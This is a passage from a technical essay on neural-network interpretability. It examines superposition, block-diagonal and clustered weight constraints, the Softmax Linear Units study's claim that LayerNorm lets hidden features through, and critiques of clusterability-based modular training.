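They attribute the difference to what each arrangement leaves free to vary. A large group can divide capacity among its features in any way, but that division fixes the relative lengths of the features' directions. With several small groups, the capacities in each must add up to a whole number, but each group's lengths can be scaled separately. The autoencoder apparently gains from small groups, while the quadratic model does not, because its best lengths are already proportional to capacity.

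Small groups can make a layer easier to interpret, because some rotation of the layer makes each neuron respond to only a few features. With one large group, neurons respond to many features whichever rotation we choose. Scherlis and colleagues therefore suggest that we might be able to control how polysemantic a network is through its architecture.

We should expect a block-diagonal pattern of interference from a layer that has filled its capacity with overlapping features, so the pattern is no evidence against superposition. Nothing acts on the autoencoder's hidden activations individually, so we can rotate them without changing any output. One rotation puts each of the 30 opposite pairs on its own neuron. The network then consists of 30 blocks of one neuron each, and every weight between blocks is exactly zero. It satisfies the strictest possible block constraint with no increase in loss,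 but each of the 60 features still has only half a dimension.

Outside these idealized cases, the pattern is approximate. In the 3,200 autoencoders that Ivanov and colleagues trained, a few features spread over several groups when sparsity was high. The researchers have confirmed only in toy models that layers fill their capacity, so it's unclear how closely a language model's features follow the pattern.

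### Which features share a group

If features are independent and equally common, the loss doesn't depend on which of them share a group, so chance should decide the grouping. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tested this by training ten small models in each of several settings and comparing the angles between the same features across models. A correlation of 1 would mean that every model arranged its features the same way. The average correlation between models was 0.17 to 0.18 with uncorrelated inputs, 0.25 to 0.47 when inputs were correlated in pairs, and 0.80 to 0.92 when correlations ran through the whole set.

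To study the effects of those correlations, Elhage and colleagues built sets of features that are always active together, like "fur", "ears" and "eyes" in pictures of animals, although the strength of each varies independently. They also built sets in which only one feature can be active at a time.

Features that occur together tend to be at right angles, in different groups. If there aren't enough dimensions for that, they lie side by side, so that interference between them is positive. With still fewer dimensions, they collapse into one direction, and the network represents roughly their sum and loses the difference. Features that never occur together tend to share a group and point in opposite directions.

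One experiment used two sets of three correlated features in three dimensions. Training often paired each feature with one from the other set, and the two pointed in opposite directions along the same axis. If the sets were animals and buildings, "fur" might share an axis with "windows", and "ears" with "doors". In a larger network, the features within each correlated set were nearly at right angles, even though the network as a whole was in superposition. Elhage and colleagues call this a local almost-orthogonal basis. Someone who looked only at pictures of animals would see hardly any superposition. The researchers warn that such a partial view can't support claims about a model's safety, which have to cover all inputs.

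### The cost of grouping features by task

Modules organized by task do the opposite. A module for animals puts "fur", "ears" and "eyes" into the same few dimensions because they are useful together, which is also why they tend to be active together.

Two independent features that are each active on 1% of inputs coincide on $0.01 \times 0.01$, or 0.01%, of inputs. Suppose instead that both belong to a topic present on 10% of inputs, and that within the topic each is active on a tenth of inputs, independently of the other. Each feature is still active on 1% of all inputs, but they coincide on $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1$, or 0.1%, ten times as often.

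When two features of strength 1 are stored in opposite directions with a ReLU, the average squared error is twice the probability that both are active at once. That is 0.0002 for the independent pair and 0.002 for the pair from the same topic, against 0.01 for dropping one feature. Overlap inside the task module causes ten times as much error as overlap between independent features, but still only a fifth as much as dropping a feature. We should therefore expect training to keep the superposition inside the module despite the additional error.

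Measuring only the directions would not reveal this change. Suppose a layer has ten dimensions and must store ten animal features and ten building features, and no input contains both an animal and a building. An unconstrained network can give each animal feature its own axis and store one building feature in the opposite direction on each axis. The ReLU then removes all the interference, whichever topic appears, and the reconstruction is exact.

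If the layer is split into an animal module and a building module with five dimensions each, the ten animal features have to fit into five dimensions, for example as five opposite pairs. The network then makes an error whenever both members of a pair appear in the same picture. The split and unsplit networks have the same feature excess and total squared overlap, and every feature has a capacity of one half in both. Only the number of harmful coincidences changes, from zero without the split to a positive number with it.

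When dimensions are scarce, grouping features by task puts together the features most likely to interfere with each other. The animal module could avoid this if it had ten dimensions, enough to give each of its features its own. The unconstrained network would usually make some errors too, because topics sometimes occur together.

### When overlap helps

Features that occur together often enough can share a direction instead of pointing in opposite directions. Suppose two features, each with strength 1 when present and 0 when absent, share a direction scaled so that both readings equal the average of the two strengths. The readings are right when both features are present or both are absent. If only one is present, each reading is 0.5, and the two squared errors add up to 0.5.

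Let $p$ be the probability that each feature is active and $c$ the probability that both are. Exactly one is active with probability $2(p - c)$, so merging the features gives a loss of $p - c$. Pointing them in opposite directions gives a loss of $2c$, and dropping one gives a loss of $p$. Merging is therefore better than using opposite directions when $c > p/3$, which means each feature is active more than a third of the time that the other is.

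| Pair of features | Both active | Opposite | Merged | One dropped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent, 1% each | 0.01% | 0.0002 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |
| Same topic, 1% each | 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.01 |
| Independent, 6% each | 0.36% | 0.0072 | 0.0564 | 0.06 |
| Same topic, 6% each | 3.6% | 0.072 | 0.024 | 0.06 |

In the last row, the topic is again present on 10% of inputs, and each feature is active on 60% of those. Merging the two features gives the lowest error when a task module has to fit both into one dimension. But when only one is present, the output is the same whichever it is. An unconstrained network could pair each with an independent feature from another topic and keep them distinct, with an error of 0.0072 per pair instead of 0.024. The merged features each have a capacity of one half, as in an opposite pair, because capacity depends on the square of the dot product, so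 its sign doesn't matter.

In larger sets of features, overlap can help without erasing the differences, as it did for "December" and "Christmas" in the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained on a vocabulary of 10,000 words. They point out that in the correlated sets of Elhage and colleagues, features differ too much for a few shared directions to capture most of the variation. In real text, many words vary together along a much smaller number of common patterns, so a network can store those patterns and reconstruct each word partly from its neighbors. In one of Prieto and colleagues' networks, no two of the directions for the twelve months were at right angles, but a purely linear readout still recovered 98% of the months' variance.

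For example, the network barely reconstructs the word "Beatles" when it is presented alone. In real passages, the network recovers more than half of the word's variance, because related words such as the band members' surnames contribute to its reconstruction. Interference improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained the word. When the related words appear without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU mostly suppress the false signal.

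Layer width and training affect how common such helpful overlap is. With 200 dimensions, words formed clear clusters by meaning, such as sports or proper names. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The penalty favors shared patterns because storing $d$ features as distinct directions of length 1 requires a total squared length of about $d$, while the best linear compression into $m$ dimensions needs only $m$. Both kinds of overlap can occur in one network. In a network with 800 dimensions, 522 of the most frequent words passed a test for linear recovery, while 4,073 others could be recovered only with a nonlinear readout.

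These clusters look more like task modules than the mixed pairs of Elhage and colleagues do. Grouping related features can therefore be useful, especially in a narrow layer trained with weight decay. It works best when the features usually appear together and the network rarely needs to distinguish them. For features that share a topic but rarely appear together, like the two in the 1% example, using opposite directions still gives a much lower loss than merging them.

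A coherent cluster can also hide the loss of information about individual words. Prieto and colleagues found that words lay near related words even when the network failed to recover most of their variance. A module full of medical terms could therefore look well organized while representing many of them only as "something medical".

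## Softmax linear units: clearer neurons and hidden features

In June 2022, shortly before *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared, many of the same researchers at Anthropic tried to train language models with less superposition by changing the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each layer. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found that people could make sense of many more neurons in the altered models. They also suspected that other features had moved into small activations, where a researcher looking for clear neurons would miss them. Their models had no block constraint, but the study is an early example of how a constraint meant to remove superposition might relocate it.

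### A competition between neurons

Each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward part, or MLP. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to get one input for each of its neurons, applies an activation function, and multiplies the results by another matrix. Many language models use the activation function GeLU, which is close to $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(1.7x)$. The sigmoid is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the neuron's own input, so the neurons don't affect one another at this step.

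The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, replaces the sigmoid with a softmax:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The fractions are positive and add up to 1 across the layer, so one neuron's share can grow only if the total share of the others shrinks. For example, SoLU turns $(4, 1, 4, 1)$ into about $(1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02)$. The large values shrink by about half, and the small ones fall nearly to zero.

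This competition penalizes features that are spread over many neurons. A feature with its own neuron might produce the inputs $(4, 0, 0, 0)$, which SoLU turns into about $(3.79, 0, 0, 0)$. A feature spread over four neurons might produce $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, which becomes about $(0.44, -0.06, 0.44, -0.06)$. The single-neuron pattern keeps 95% of its length, while the spread pattern keeps 31%. Doubling the spread pattern, so that both start with the same length, raises its percentage only to 35%. Features in superposition can't all have their own neurons, so Elhage and colleagues hoped that a penalty on spreading would discourage superposition.

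### What LayerNorm restored

In preliminary experiments, SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret. But the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller, and the performance gap was wider for larger models. The researchers then added an operation called LayerNorm directly after the SoLU, and the gap disappeared. Across sizes from 10 million to 50 billion parameters, each SoLU model matched an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size. Results on most language tasks were similar, although the SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions.

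Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, had introduced LayerNorm to speed up training. It puts a layer's activations on a standard scale, separately for each input:

$$\text{LN}(a)_i = g_i\,\frac{a_i - \mu}{\sigma} + b_i$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the activations across the layer's neurons, and $g_i$ and $b_i$ are a learned gain and bias for each neuron. With gains of 1 and biases of 0, the output always has a standard deviation of 1, so a vector of four activations always comes out with length 2, however short it was before. (The exception is a vector whose entries are all equal, which becomes zero.)

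The following table applies both steps to the single-neuron pattern, the spread pattern and the sum of the two:

| Pattern | Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| Spread | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| Both at once | (5, −1, 1, −1) | (4.89, 0.00, 0.02, 0.00) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.57, −0.58) |

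After SoLU, the spread pattern is a sixth as long as the single-neuron pattern. LayerNorm then rescales both to length 2, which restores the spread pattern to exactly what it was before SoLU. The next matrix therefore receives it at full strength, even though it would have looked negligible to someone inspecting the activations between the two steps.

When both patterns are active, the spread one nearly disappears. The gap between the second and third neurons is 2 when the spread pattern occurs alone, but only about 0.01 when the single-neuron pattern is also active. This fits Elhage and colleagues' hypothesis that SoLU sorts features into two tiers. Features aligned with neurons dominate whenever they are active. The others have a large effect only when no aligned feature is active, because LayerNorm then scales their small activations back up.

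Multiplying all the activations by the same positive number doesn't change LayerNorm's output. The denominator of the softmax is the same for every neuron in the layer, so it cancels:

$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x)) = \text{LN}(x\,e^{x})$$

Replacing SoLU with $x\,e^x$ in a trained model would leave its outputs almost exactly the same. They would differ very slightly because LayerNorm includes a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. There is still a push towards single neurons, because $e^x$ makes large inputs dominate small ones.

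However, the activations before LayerNorm, which the researchers examined, would change. The denominator shrinks them by a different amount for each token, and this affects which pieces of text activate a neuron most strongly. So some of the apparent gain in clarity could come from examining activations before LayerNorm, without any difference in what the network computes.

### Neurons judged at a glance

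To measure the gain, Elhage and colleagues compared SoLU models with ordinary ones at five sizes, from 1 to 64 layers. They picked 60 random neurons from each model, 600 in all. For each neuron, an evaluator saw about 20 passages that activated it strongly and had one or two minutes to find a rule. The neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. The evaluators were some of the authors (three, according to the forum summary *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*), but they didn't know which model a neuron came from.

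The researchers judged about 35% of neurons interpretable in ordinary models with 1 to 40 layers, and about 60% in SoLU models of the same sizes. With 60 neurons from each model, the 25-point gap at a single size is nearly three times its standard error. The gap was similar at all four sizes, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In the 64-layer models, which had about 50 billion parameters, the shares were 33% and 42%. That gap is about as large as its standard error, so the result is consistent with a small benefit or none. The researchers suggested that larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognize, or that something about training very deep models weakens the effect.

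"Softmax Linear Units" also describes a 16-layer model trained with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU. It scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model. LayerNorm alone therefore seems to make neurons somewhat clearer, which the hidden-features hypothesis doesn't explain.

The clear neurons were useful in practice. Before SoLU, the researchers had made very little progress in interpreting the first MLP layer of any model. In the SoLU models, they found early neurons that each responded to the word "die" in only one language (German, Dutch or Afrikaans). A middle-layer neuron responded to numbers that counted people but not to numbers that counted other things. Neurons like these can be clear and useful even if the rest of the network still has superposition.

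### Below the strongest activations

If LayerNorm restores hidden features, they should appear after it, among activations that were weak before it. Elhage and colleagues looked at examples across the full range of activation strengths for a variety of neurons. They had the impression that seemingly interpretable neurons responded to many more unrelated things after LayerNorm, especially when only slightly active.

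One of the researchers checked this for a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right", mostly when they describe parts of the body. He sorted about a thousand examples from before and after LayerNorm by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and covered only one neuron, and he knew which examples came from before LayerNorm and which came from after. The researchers still thought the effect was too striking to be due to bias.

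The comparison shows that unrelated activity reaches the next matrix, which is necessary for the hidden-features hypothesis but doesn't establish it. LayerNorm amplifies weak activity whether or not the rest of the network uses it, so meaningless noise would also look more prominent after LayerNorm when no strong feature was present. To show that the weak activations carry useful features, someone would have to remove them and find that the model's predictions got worse.

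"Softmax Linear Units" later added a warning about its blinded test. The hope had been that a neuron which responds to one thing when strongly active would usually respond to the same thing when weakly active. Further experiments made this seem less likely, particularly for models designed to have clear strong activations. SoLU is such a design, since it shrinks weak activations and spread-out patterns. The test may therefore have measured how interpretable SoLU made each neuron's strong activations, without showing what its weaker ones represent. One evaluator, who was less willing to ignore small activations, found a bigger advantage for SoLU, with about 20% of neurons interpretable in the ordinary models and 60% in the SoLU models, but this evaluator was also looking at activations from before LayerNorm.

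Anthropic eventually gave up on using sparse activations to remove polysemantic neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This constraint eliminated superposition, but individual neurons still responded to several unrelated features.

They explain this with a network that has a single neuron, which either fires or doesn't. Four equally likely features, A to D, never occur together, and each determines the next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3$, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens, but the loss is only $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, so training favors the ambiguous neuron.

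This depends on the loss function. The figures above use cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. With squared error, both arrangements have a loss of 0.5, so the ambiguous neuron has no advantage. With cross-entropy, preventing overlap isn't enough to give each neuron a single meaning, because the network can achieve a lower loss by merging features, even though this loses the distinction between them. Bricken and colleagues concluded that architectural changes could not produce language models in which every neuron has one meaning. They turned to sparse autoencoders and judged the resulting features by examples from the full range of activations.

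### Hidden features or easier training?

The case for relocation depends largely on why LayerNorm restored performance. Elhage and colleagues had added it to fix the scale of the activations and make training easier, but they came to believe that at least part of the improvement came from features in superposition that passed through as small activations. They called the improvement circumstantial evidence for the superposition hypothesis, since performance fell when SoLU suppressed spread-out features and recovered when LayerNorm let them through again.

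There is good evidence that LayerNorm in this position also helps when there is no SoLU to undo. *NormFormer* (Shleifer, Weston and Ott, 2021) added one between the activation function and the second matrix of ordinary GeLU models, along with three other changes. Removing only this LayerNorm from a model with 125 million parameters raised its perplexity from 15.88 to 16.14. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the loss rose by about 0.016 nats.

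This general benefit looks too small to explain the SoLU result. In the SoLU study, a 5% change in effective model size corresponded to a change in loss of about 0.01 nats. At that rate, shrinking a model by 30 to 50% raises its loss by roughly 0.07 to 0.14 nats, four to nine times the gain in the GeLU model. The two studies used different data and model sizes, so this ratio is only approximate.

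SoLU might also create a training problem that LayerNorm solves. At the start of training, the weights are random, so usually no neuron dominates. In a layer with 4,096 neurons, the softmax then multiplies each input by roughly 1/4096, and the layer contributes almost nothing to the residual stream. LayerNorm would correct this even if the trained network had no hidden features.

Shen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on ReLU and Softmax in Transformer*, observed a similar problem in a translation model. When they replaced the ReLU in its feed-forward layers with a plain softmax, without multiplying by $x$ as SoLU does, its BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, fell from 34.22 to 33.08. The variance of the layers' output was only 1% of that of the residual stream, compared with 27% for ReLU. Adding a LayerNorm raised this ratio to 34% and returned the score to 34.21. They attributed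 the original drop mainly to the layers' tiny output.

This is the same pattern of loss and recovery, but it doesn't rule out hidden features. Shen and colleagues put their LayerNorm after the second matrix rather than before it. Because that matrix is linear, a pattern of activations shrunk to a tenth of its size contributes a tenth as much to the output, and LayerNorm can scale that contribution back up. Their LayerNorm could have both restored spread-out features and fixed the overall scale.

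A better experiment would replace LayerNorm with a multiplier that is the same for every input. This could fix a layer's overall scale, but it couldn't boost the inputs on which only spread-out features are active. If performance recovered fully, the hidden-features explanation would be much weaker. Elhage and colleagues report no such experiment, so their results don't show how much of the recovery came from each cause. The arithmetic proves that LayerNorm gives spread-out features a way through the layer, and it would be surprising if training made no use of it.

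Good performance and clear neurons don't by themselves imply that a network has hidden features. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) made the neurons of small networks respond to fewer features without increasing the loss. They steered training towards a different local minimum, a solution that small changes to the weights can't improve. Some networks may therefore have polysemantic neurons that aren't necessary for their performance. SoLU could have removed some of these without hurting performance, while hiding other features.

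SoLU could also have removed features altogether. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) joined the early layers of one small model to the later layers of another, using a learned linear map to translate between them. At every layer they tried, feeding a SoLU model's activations into a GeLU model raised the loss more than doing the reverse. The map doesn't seem to have been harder to learn for SoLU models, since joining two identical SoLU models worked better than joining two identical GeLU models. Brown and colleagues conjecture that SoLU reduces the capacity of the hidden layers. If so, SoLU removed some features rather than relocating them. But the models had only three or four layers, and a linear map might also fail because a SoLU model stores the same information in a different form.

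Later papers sometimes present relocation as more settled than this. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) says the original study found that SoLU pushed polysemanticity into other neurons and LayerNorm. The original study was more careful, saying that LayerNorm "may allow superposition to be smuggled through". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, keeps some of that caution, saying the result suggests that a local constraint may leave the incentive for superposition in place. It uses this to motivate constraints on the whole network, such as training with sparse weights.

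### How far the comparison with blocks goes

SoLU weakens any feature that is spread over several neurons, so training favors solutions that put features on single neurons or get around the penalty. But a block constraint doesn't penalize spreading a feature over neurons within the same block.

We should therefore not expect blocks alone to reproduce SoLU's gain in clear neurons. With SoLU, LayerNorm allowed superposition to move to a part of the network the constraint didn't reach. Blocks don't require such a move, because features can still overlap inside them. In the capacity calculation for a linear layer, a balanced split changed neither the best loss nor the amount of overlap. SoLU is a closer comparison for designs that also penalize overlap inside each block, for example by allowing only a few of its neurons to be active at a time.

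The SoLU study gives reason for caution when one part of a network becomes easier to read. This happened in the SoLU models while the overall loss hardly changed, and an unconstrained step came right after the part that people were examining. If a blocked network shows the same combination, researchers should examine its unconstrained parts before they conclude that superposition has gone. But we can't use the study to predict how much overlap a blocked network would keep, or where, because none of its models had blocked weights. It also didn't measure total superposition in any model, so we can't say whether the total fell even with SoLU.

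LayerNorm can also undermine the separation between blocks. Suppose a layer has two blocks of two neurons each, with no weights between them. If the activations are $(0, 0)$ in block A and $(1, -1)$ in block B, a LayerNorm over all four neurons turns B's activations into $(1.41, -1.41)$. If A's activations are $(4, -4)$ instead, B's become $(0.34, -0.34)$. The change in A makes B's output about four times smaller, which a researcher who studied B alone could not explain.

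Normalizing each block separately prevents this, and Elhage and colleagues did something similar for practical reasons. They split their larger models across several processors and applied the softmax and LayerNorm separately to each processor's subset of neurons. In informal experiments, they noticed no substantial effect on performance or interpretability. This is the closest the study came to testing blocks, but it wasn't very close, because the weight matrices still connected every subset to the whole residual stream and hardware determined the subsets. The researchers also gave no figures for the comparison.

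Separate normalization can even help spread-out features get through, by shielding them from the competition between neurons that was meant to discourage them. Suppose a layer has eight neurons, with the single-neuron pattern $(4, 0, 0, 0)$ on the first four and the spread pattern $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ on the rest. If SoLU and LayerNorm act on all eight together, the strong neuron shrinks the gap between the spread pattern's high and low values from 2 to 0.04. If they act on each group of four separately, the strong neuron doesn't affect the other group, and the gap is still 2 after LayerNorm.

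## Networks trained to have separate clusters of weights

Researchers have used training penalties to divide networks into blocks since at least 2021, when *Clusterability in Neural Networks* tested one. Liu and colleagues followed in 2023 with their penalty on long connections. An earlier version of the 2021 work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), described ordinary trained networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

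Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) ran the fullest test of whether such clusters help with interpretation. They titled their paper *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* in February 2025, but by July they had renamed it *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* and reversed one of its main conclusions.

### A score for separation

Take one weight matrix $W$, divide its input neurons and its output neurons into $k$ groups each, and pair the groups up. Each pair is a cluster. Golechha and colleagues define the clusterability of the matrix as the share of its squared weight that lies inside clusters:

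$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j \text{ in the same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$$

A score of 1 means that every weight between clusters is zero. A random matrix with $k$ equal clusters scores about $1/k$. When the researchers used an algorithm to look for two clusters in an ordinary image classifier, the score was about 0.6, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. Ordinary training may produce some clustering, but far too little to study the clusters separately.

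They therefore trained networks to raise the score, using the loss

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} - \lambda C$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss and $\lambda$ sets how much separation counts. (They give $\lambda$ as 40 in one place and 20 in another, and found similar results for various values.)

Each layer was cut into four equal runs of neighboring neurons, with no search for natural groups. The neurons in an untrained hidden layer are interchangeable, so any equal division is as good as another, and training can then bring related weights into the same cluster. Clusters found by an algorithm gave slightly higher scores at the start, but the advantage disappeared during training. Pretrained models are harder to divide because their neurons already have roles, and an arbitrary cut may split an existing computation.

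The researchers trained small classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. They also fine-tuned the pretrained language models GPT-2 small, Pythia-70m and Gemma 1B.

High scores turned out to be easy to get. The addition transformer solved its task with every component completely clustered. Pythia-70m went from roughly chance to above 0.94 in two epochs of fine-tuning:

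| Clusters | Chance | Before | After | Signal from other clusters |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.983 | 13% |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.966 | 19% |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 | 24% |

The last column is a new calculation of the typical strength of the signal a neuron receives from other clusters, relative to the signal from its own, if all incoming activations are uncorrelated and equally strong. At a score of 0.966, the outside signal is still about a fifth as strong as the inside one. The score looks like near-complete separation because squaring the weights makes many small ones seem negligible, even when their combined effect isn't.

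### Smaller circuits without specialized clusters

To test whether clustering made the CIFAR-10 network easier to interpret, Golechha and colleagues extracted a circuit for each class by removing every connection that didn't contribute to recognizing it. The unclustered network's circuits had 61.25% more parameters on average, so clustering made the circuits a little over a third smaller. On MNIST, the unclustered circuits were 38% larger on average, ranging from 8% to 68%.

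This is the best result in the paper, but it may follow partly from the penalty itself, which pushes most of a layer's weights towards zero. Weights close to zero will rarely end up in a circuit. The comparison was with a network trained without any penalty. An ordinary sparsity penalty, applied without regard to clusters, might have shrunk the circuits too.

The figures also seem to be older than the method. *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024) had already reported the same ten per-class increases. That paper still used an algorithm to choose the clusters, and its score summed the weights themselves instead of their squares, so positive and negative weights could cancel. The 61.25% therefore probably describes networks trained with the older penalty.

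The second hoped-for benefit was specialization. If each cluster handled its own tasks, researchers could study one behavior by examining one cluster. To test this, Golechha and colleagues switched off all clusters but one to see whether the remaining cluster was sufficient for recognizing a class, then switched off only that cluster to see whether it was necessary. In the February version of their paper, one cluster looked both necessary and sufficient for recognizing deer, and another for recognizing trucks. They concluded that clusters specialize.

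Any group of neurons will matter more for some classes than for others, so a cluster that seems selective for deer is evidence of specialization only if a random quarter of an ordinary layer is less selective. The February version reported class-by-class results only for the clustered network. In the July version, the researchers concluded that the clusters were no more specialized than those in ordinary models.

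The claims about GPT-2 changed as well. According to the February version, the modular model often needed only one or two of its four modules to predict a word correctly, while the ordinary model often needed three or four. But the paper defines this count in two incompatible ways. A figure caption treats it as the number of modules a sample needs, while an appendix defines it as the number that fail on the sample when run alone. Under the appendix's definition, a count of one would mean that each of the other three modules can predict the word correctly by itself, which would be duplication, nearly the opposite of specialization. In the July version, a single module of the modular GPT-2 failed on about 80% of samples.

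In an independent test of specialization, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026, *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*) trained image classifiers with the clusterability penalty and four clusters. They measured how much information the most active cluster gives about an image's class, which with four clusters can be at most 1.39 nats. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, the clustered network reached 0.049 and the ordinary one 0.036, a difference within the spread between runs. A network trained to send each image through a single module reached 0.649, so the task does allow specialization, but the clusterability penalty didn't produce it.

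One of their tests was more favorable to clustering. They assigned each class to the cluster that was most often the most active for it, then deleted that cluster. In one layer of the clustered network, accuracy fell by 37 percentage points on the cluster's own classes and by 16 on the others. In the ordinary network, the drops were 32 and 22. But the clustered network had divided the classes very unevenly, over the equivalent of about two and a half of its four clusters. So the clusters may have done somewhat different things without dividing up the work usefully.

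Specialization by class would have been surprising, because the penalty depends only on the sizes of weights and doesn't reward having one cluster handle deer and another handle trucks. The penalty also applied to very few of the CIFAR-10 network's weights. Golechha and colleagues count 1,024 weights between clusters, out of 271,424 parameters. This is probably a mistake, since a 64-by-64 matrix cut into four clusters has 1,024 weights inside the clusters and 3,072 between them, but even 3,072 is only 1.1% of the network. The layer before the clustered matrix has about 262,000 weights and can send any information to any cluster, and the output layer can read from all of them.

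### Counting nearly orthogonal directions

Neither circuit size nor specialization measures superposition. For that, the paper offers a theoretical argument based on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. The lemma shows that we can place $m$ points in a space of $n$ dimensions, while changing the distances between them by at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$, as long as $n > 8 \ln(m)/\varepsilon^2$. Applied to directions at right angles, and solved for $m$, this means that we can fit in

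$$m < e^{\varepsilon^2 n/8}$$

directions that are still nearly at right angles. The number grows exponentially with $n$, so many small spaces have room for far fewer directions than one large space. Golechha and colleagues leave out the constant $\varepsilon^2/8$ and compare $e^{n}$ for a whole layer with $e^{n_1} + \dots + e^{n_k}$ for $k$ blocks. They conclude that a modular layer computes with features from an exponentially smaller set, which should make the features easier to find.

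The missing constant makes a big difference. A feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, or four blocks of 768. Without the constant, the number of directions falls from $e^{3072}$ to $4e^{768}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the constant is $1/32$, and the number falls from $e^{96}$ to $4e^{24}$. Here are the results for three tolerances:

| $\varepsilon$ | One layer of 3,072 | Four blocks of 768, total | Per dimension in a block |
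|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | $5 \times 10^{41}$ | $1 \times 10^{11}$ | 34 million |
| 0.3 | $1 \times 10^{15}$ | 23,000 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 47 | 10 | less than 1 |

Each block still has plenty of room for superposition. At the loosest tolerance, the blocks lose thirty orders of magnitude of capacity but can still hold 34 million directions per dimension. Even at a tolerance of 0.3, each block can hold seven times as many features as dimensions.

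The bottom row shows that the formula isn't an upper limit. It gives only 47 directions for a layer of 3,072 neurons, although 3,072 directions fit at exact right angles. The lemma guarantees that a certain number of directions will fit, but more may fit. For a fixed tolerance, the true maximum grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the paper is right that blocks lower it.

But we can't infer from a lower ceiling how many features a network stores or how much they overlap. If a layer's features point in random directions, dividing them evenly among blocks leaves the total squared interference on each feature about the same, as it did for a balanced split in the capacity calculation. Superposition therefore stays the same even though far fewer directions are available.

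Adding up the blocks' counts also assumes that each feature stays inside one block, which a clustered weight matrix doesn't ensure. The identity matrix, for example, passes every activation on unchanged. Its only nonzero weights connect each neuron to its counterpart, so its clusterability is 1 however we cut the layer into matching clusters. If the previous layer has arranged features along $e^{96}$ nearly orthogonal directions spread over all 3,072 neurons, the identity matrix preserves all of them. The lower limit applies only if the blocks also receive separate features as inputs. In the CIFAR-10 network, an unconstrained layer feeds all four clusters, so their input features aren't kept separate.

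The February version makes a similar argument about the pieces a ReLU network divides its inputs into, each with its own linear function, and again adds the blocks' counts when it should multiply them. If two independent blocks have two neurons each, each block has four on-off patterns, and together they have sixteen, not eight. Four neurons without blocks also have sixteen.

### Clusterability and overlap are different things

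Clusterability can be perfect even when features overlap heavily. The block-diagonal matrix shown near the start has a clusterability of 1, although its first two columns have a dot product of 0.6.

The score can also be poor when features don't overlap. Suppose two features are at right angles to each other, turned 45 degrees away from the neurons, and each neuron is treated as its own cluster. Half of the squared weight lies between clusters, so the score is 0.5, no better than chance. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) describes the same situation for whole computations, which can be independent even though a rotation has spread both over every neuron. In some of the recurrent networks it studies, individual neurons show no clusters, but the researchers found separate parts that different tasks relied on when they looked at directions in the activation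 space.

To know whether clustering removed superposition, we have to measure the features themselves, which no version of the paper does. Golechha and colleagues measure the clusterability of weights, the size of circuits and the effect of deleting clusters, but not how many features a cluster has or how much those features overlap. They suggest training sparse autoencoders on the clusters as future work.

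Their addition transformer suggests that clustering can leave a network's representation largely unchanged. Ordinary transformers solve this task by representing numbers as sines and cosines of a few frequencies. The researchers found a very similar pattern in the embeddings of the completely clustered transformer, and they took this as a sign that it had learned the same algorithm. The result is not evidence that clustering changed how features were packed, but this task needs so few features that there may have been little superposition to remove.

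Features may also mix again outside the clustered matrix. The penalty scores each matrix separately, and one GPT-2 experiment applied it only to the matrices that carry information from the residual stream into the feed-forward neurons. The matrices that carry the results back could combine neurons from all four clusters, and attention layers could mix the features further before the next clustered matrix. Overlap that training had removed from one cluster could reappear one step later without changing the clusterability score.

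### Parts that every module needs

The four equal clusters could be part of the problem, if the natural modules of a network differ in size and number. Penalties on connection length avoid this. Liu and colleagues give each neuron a position in space and add

$$\lambda \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|$$

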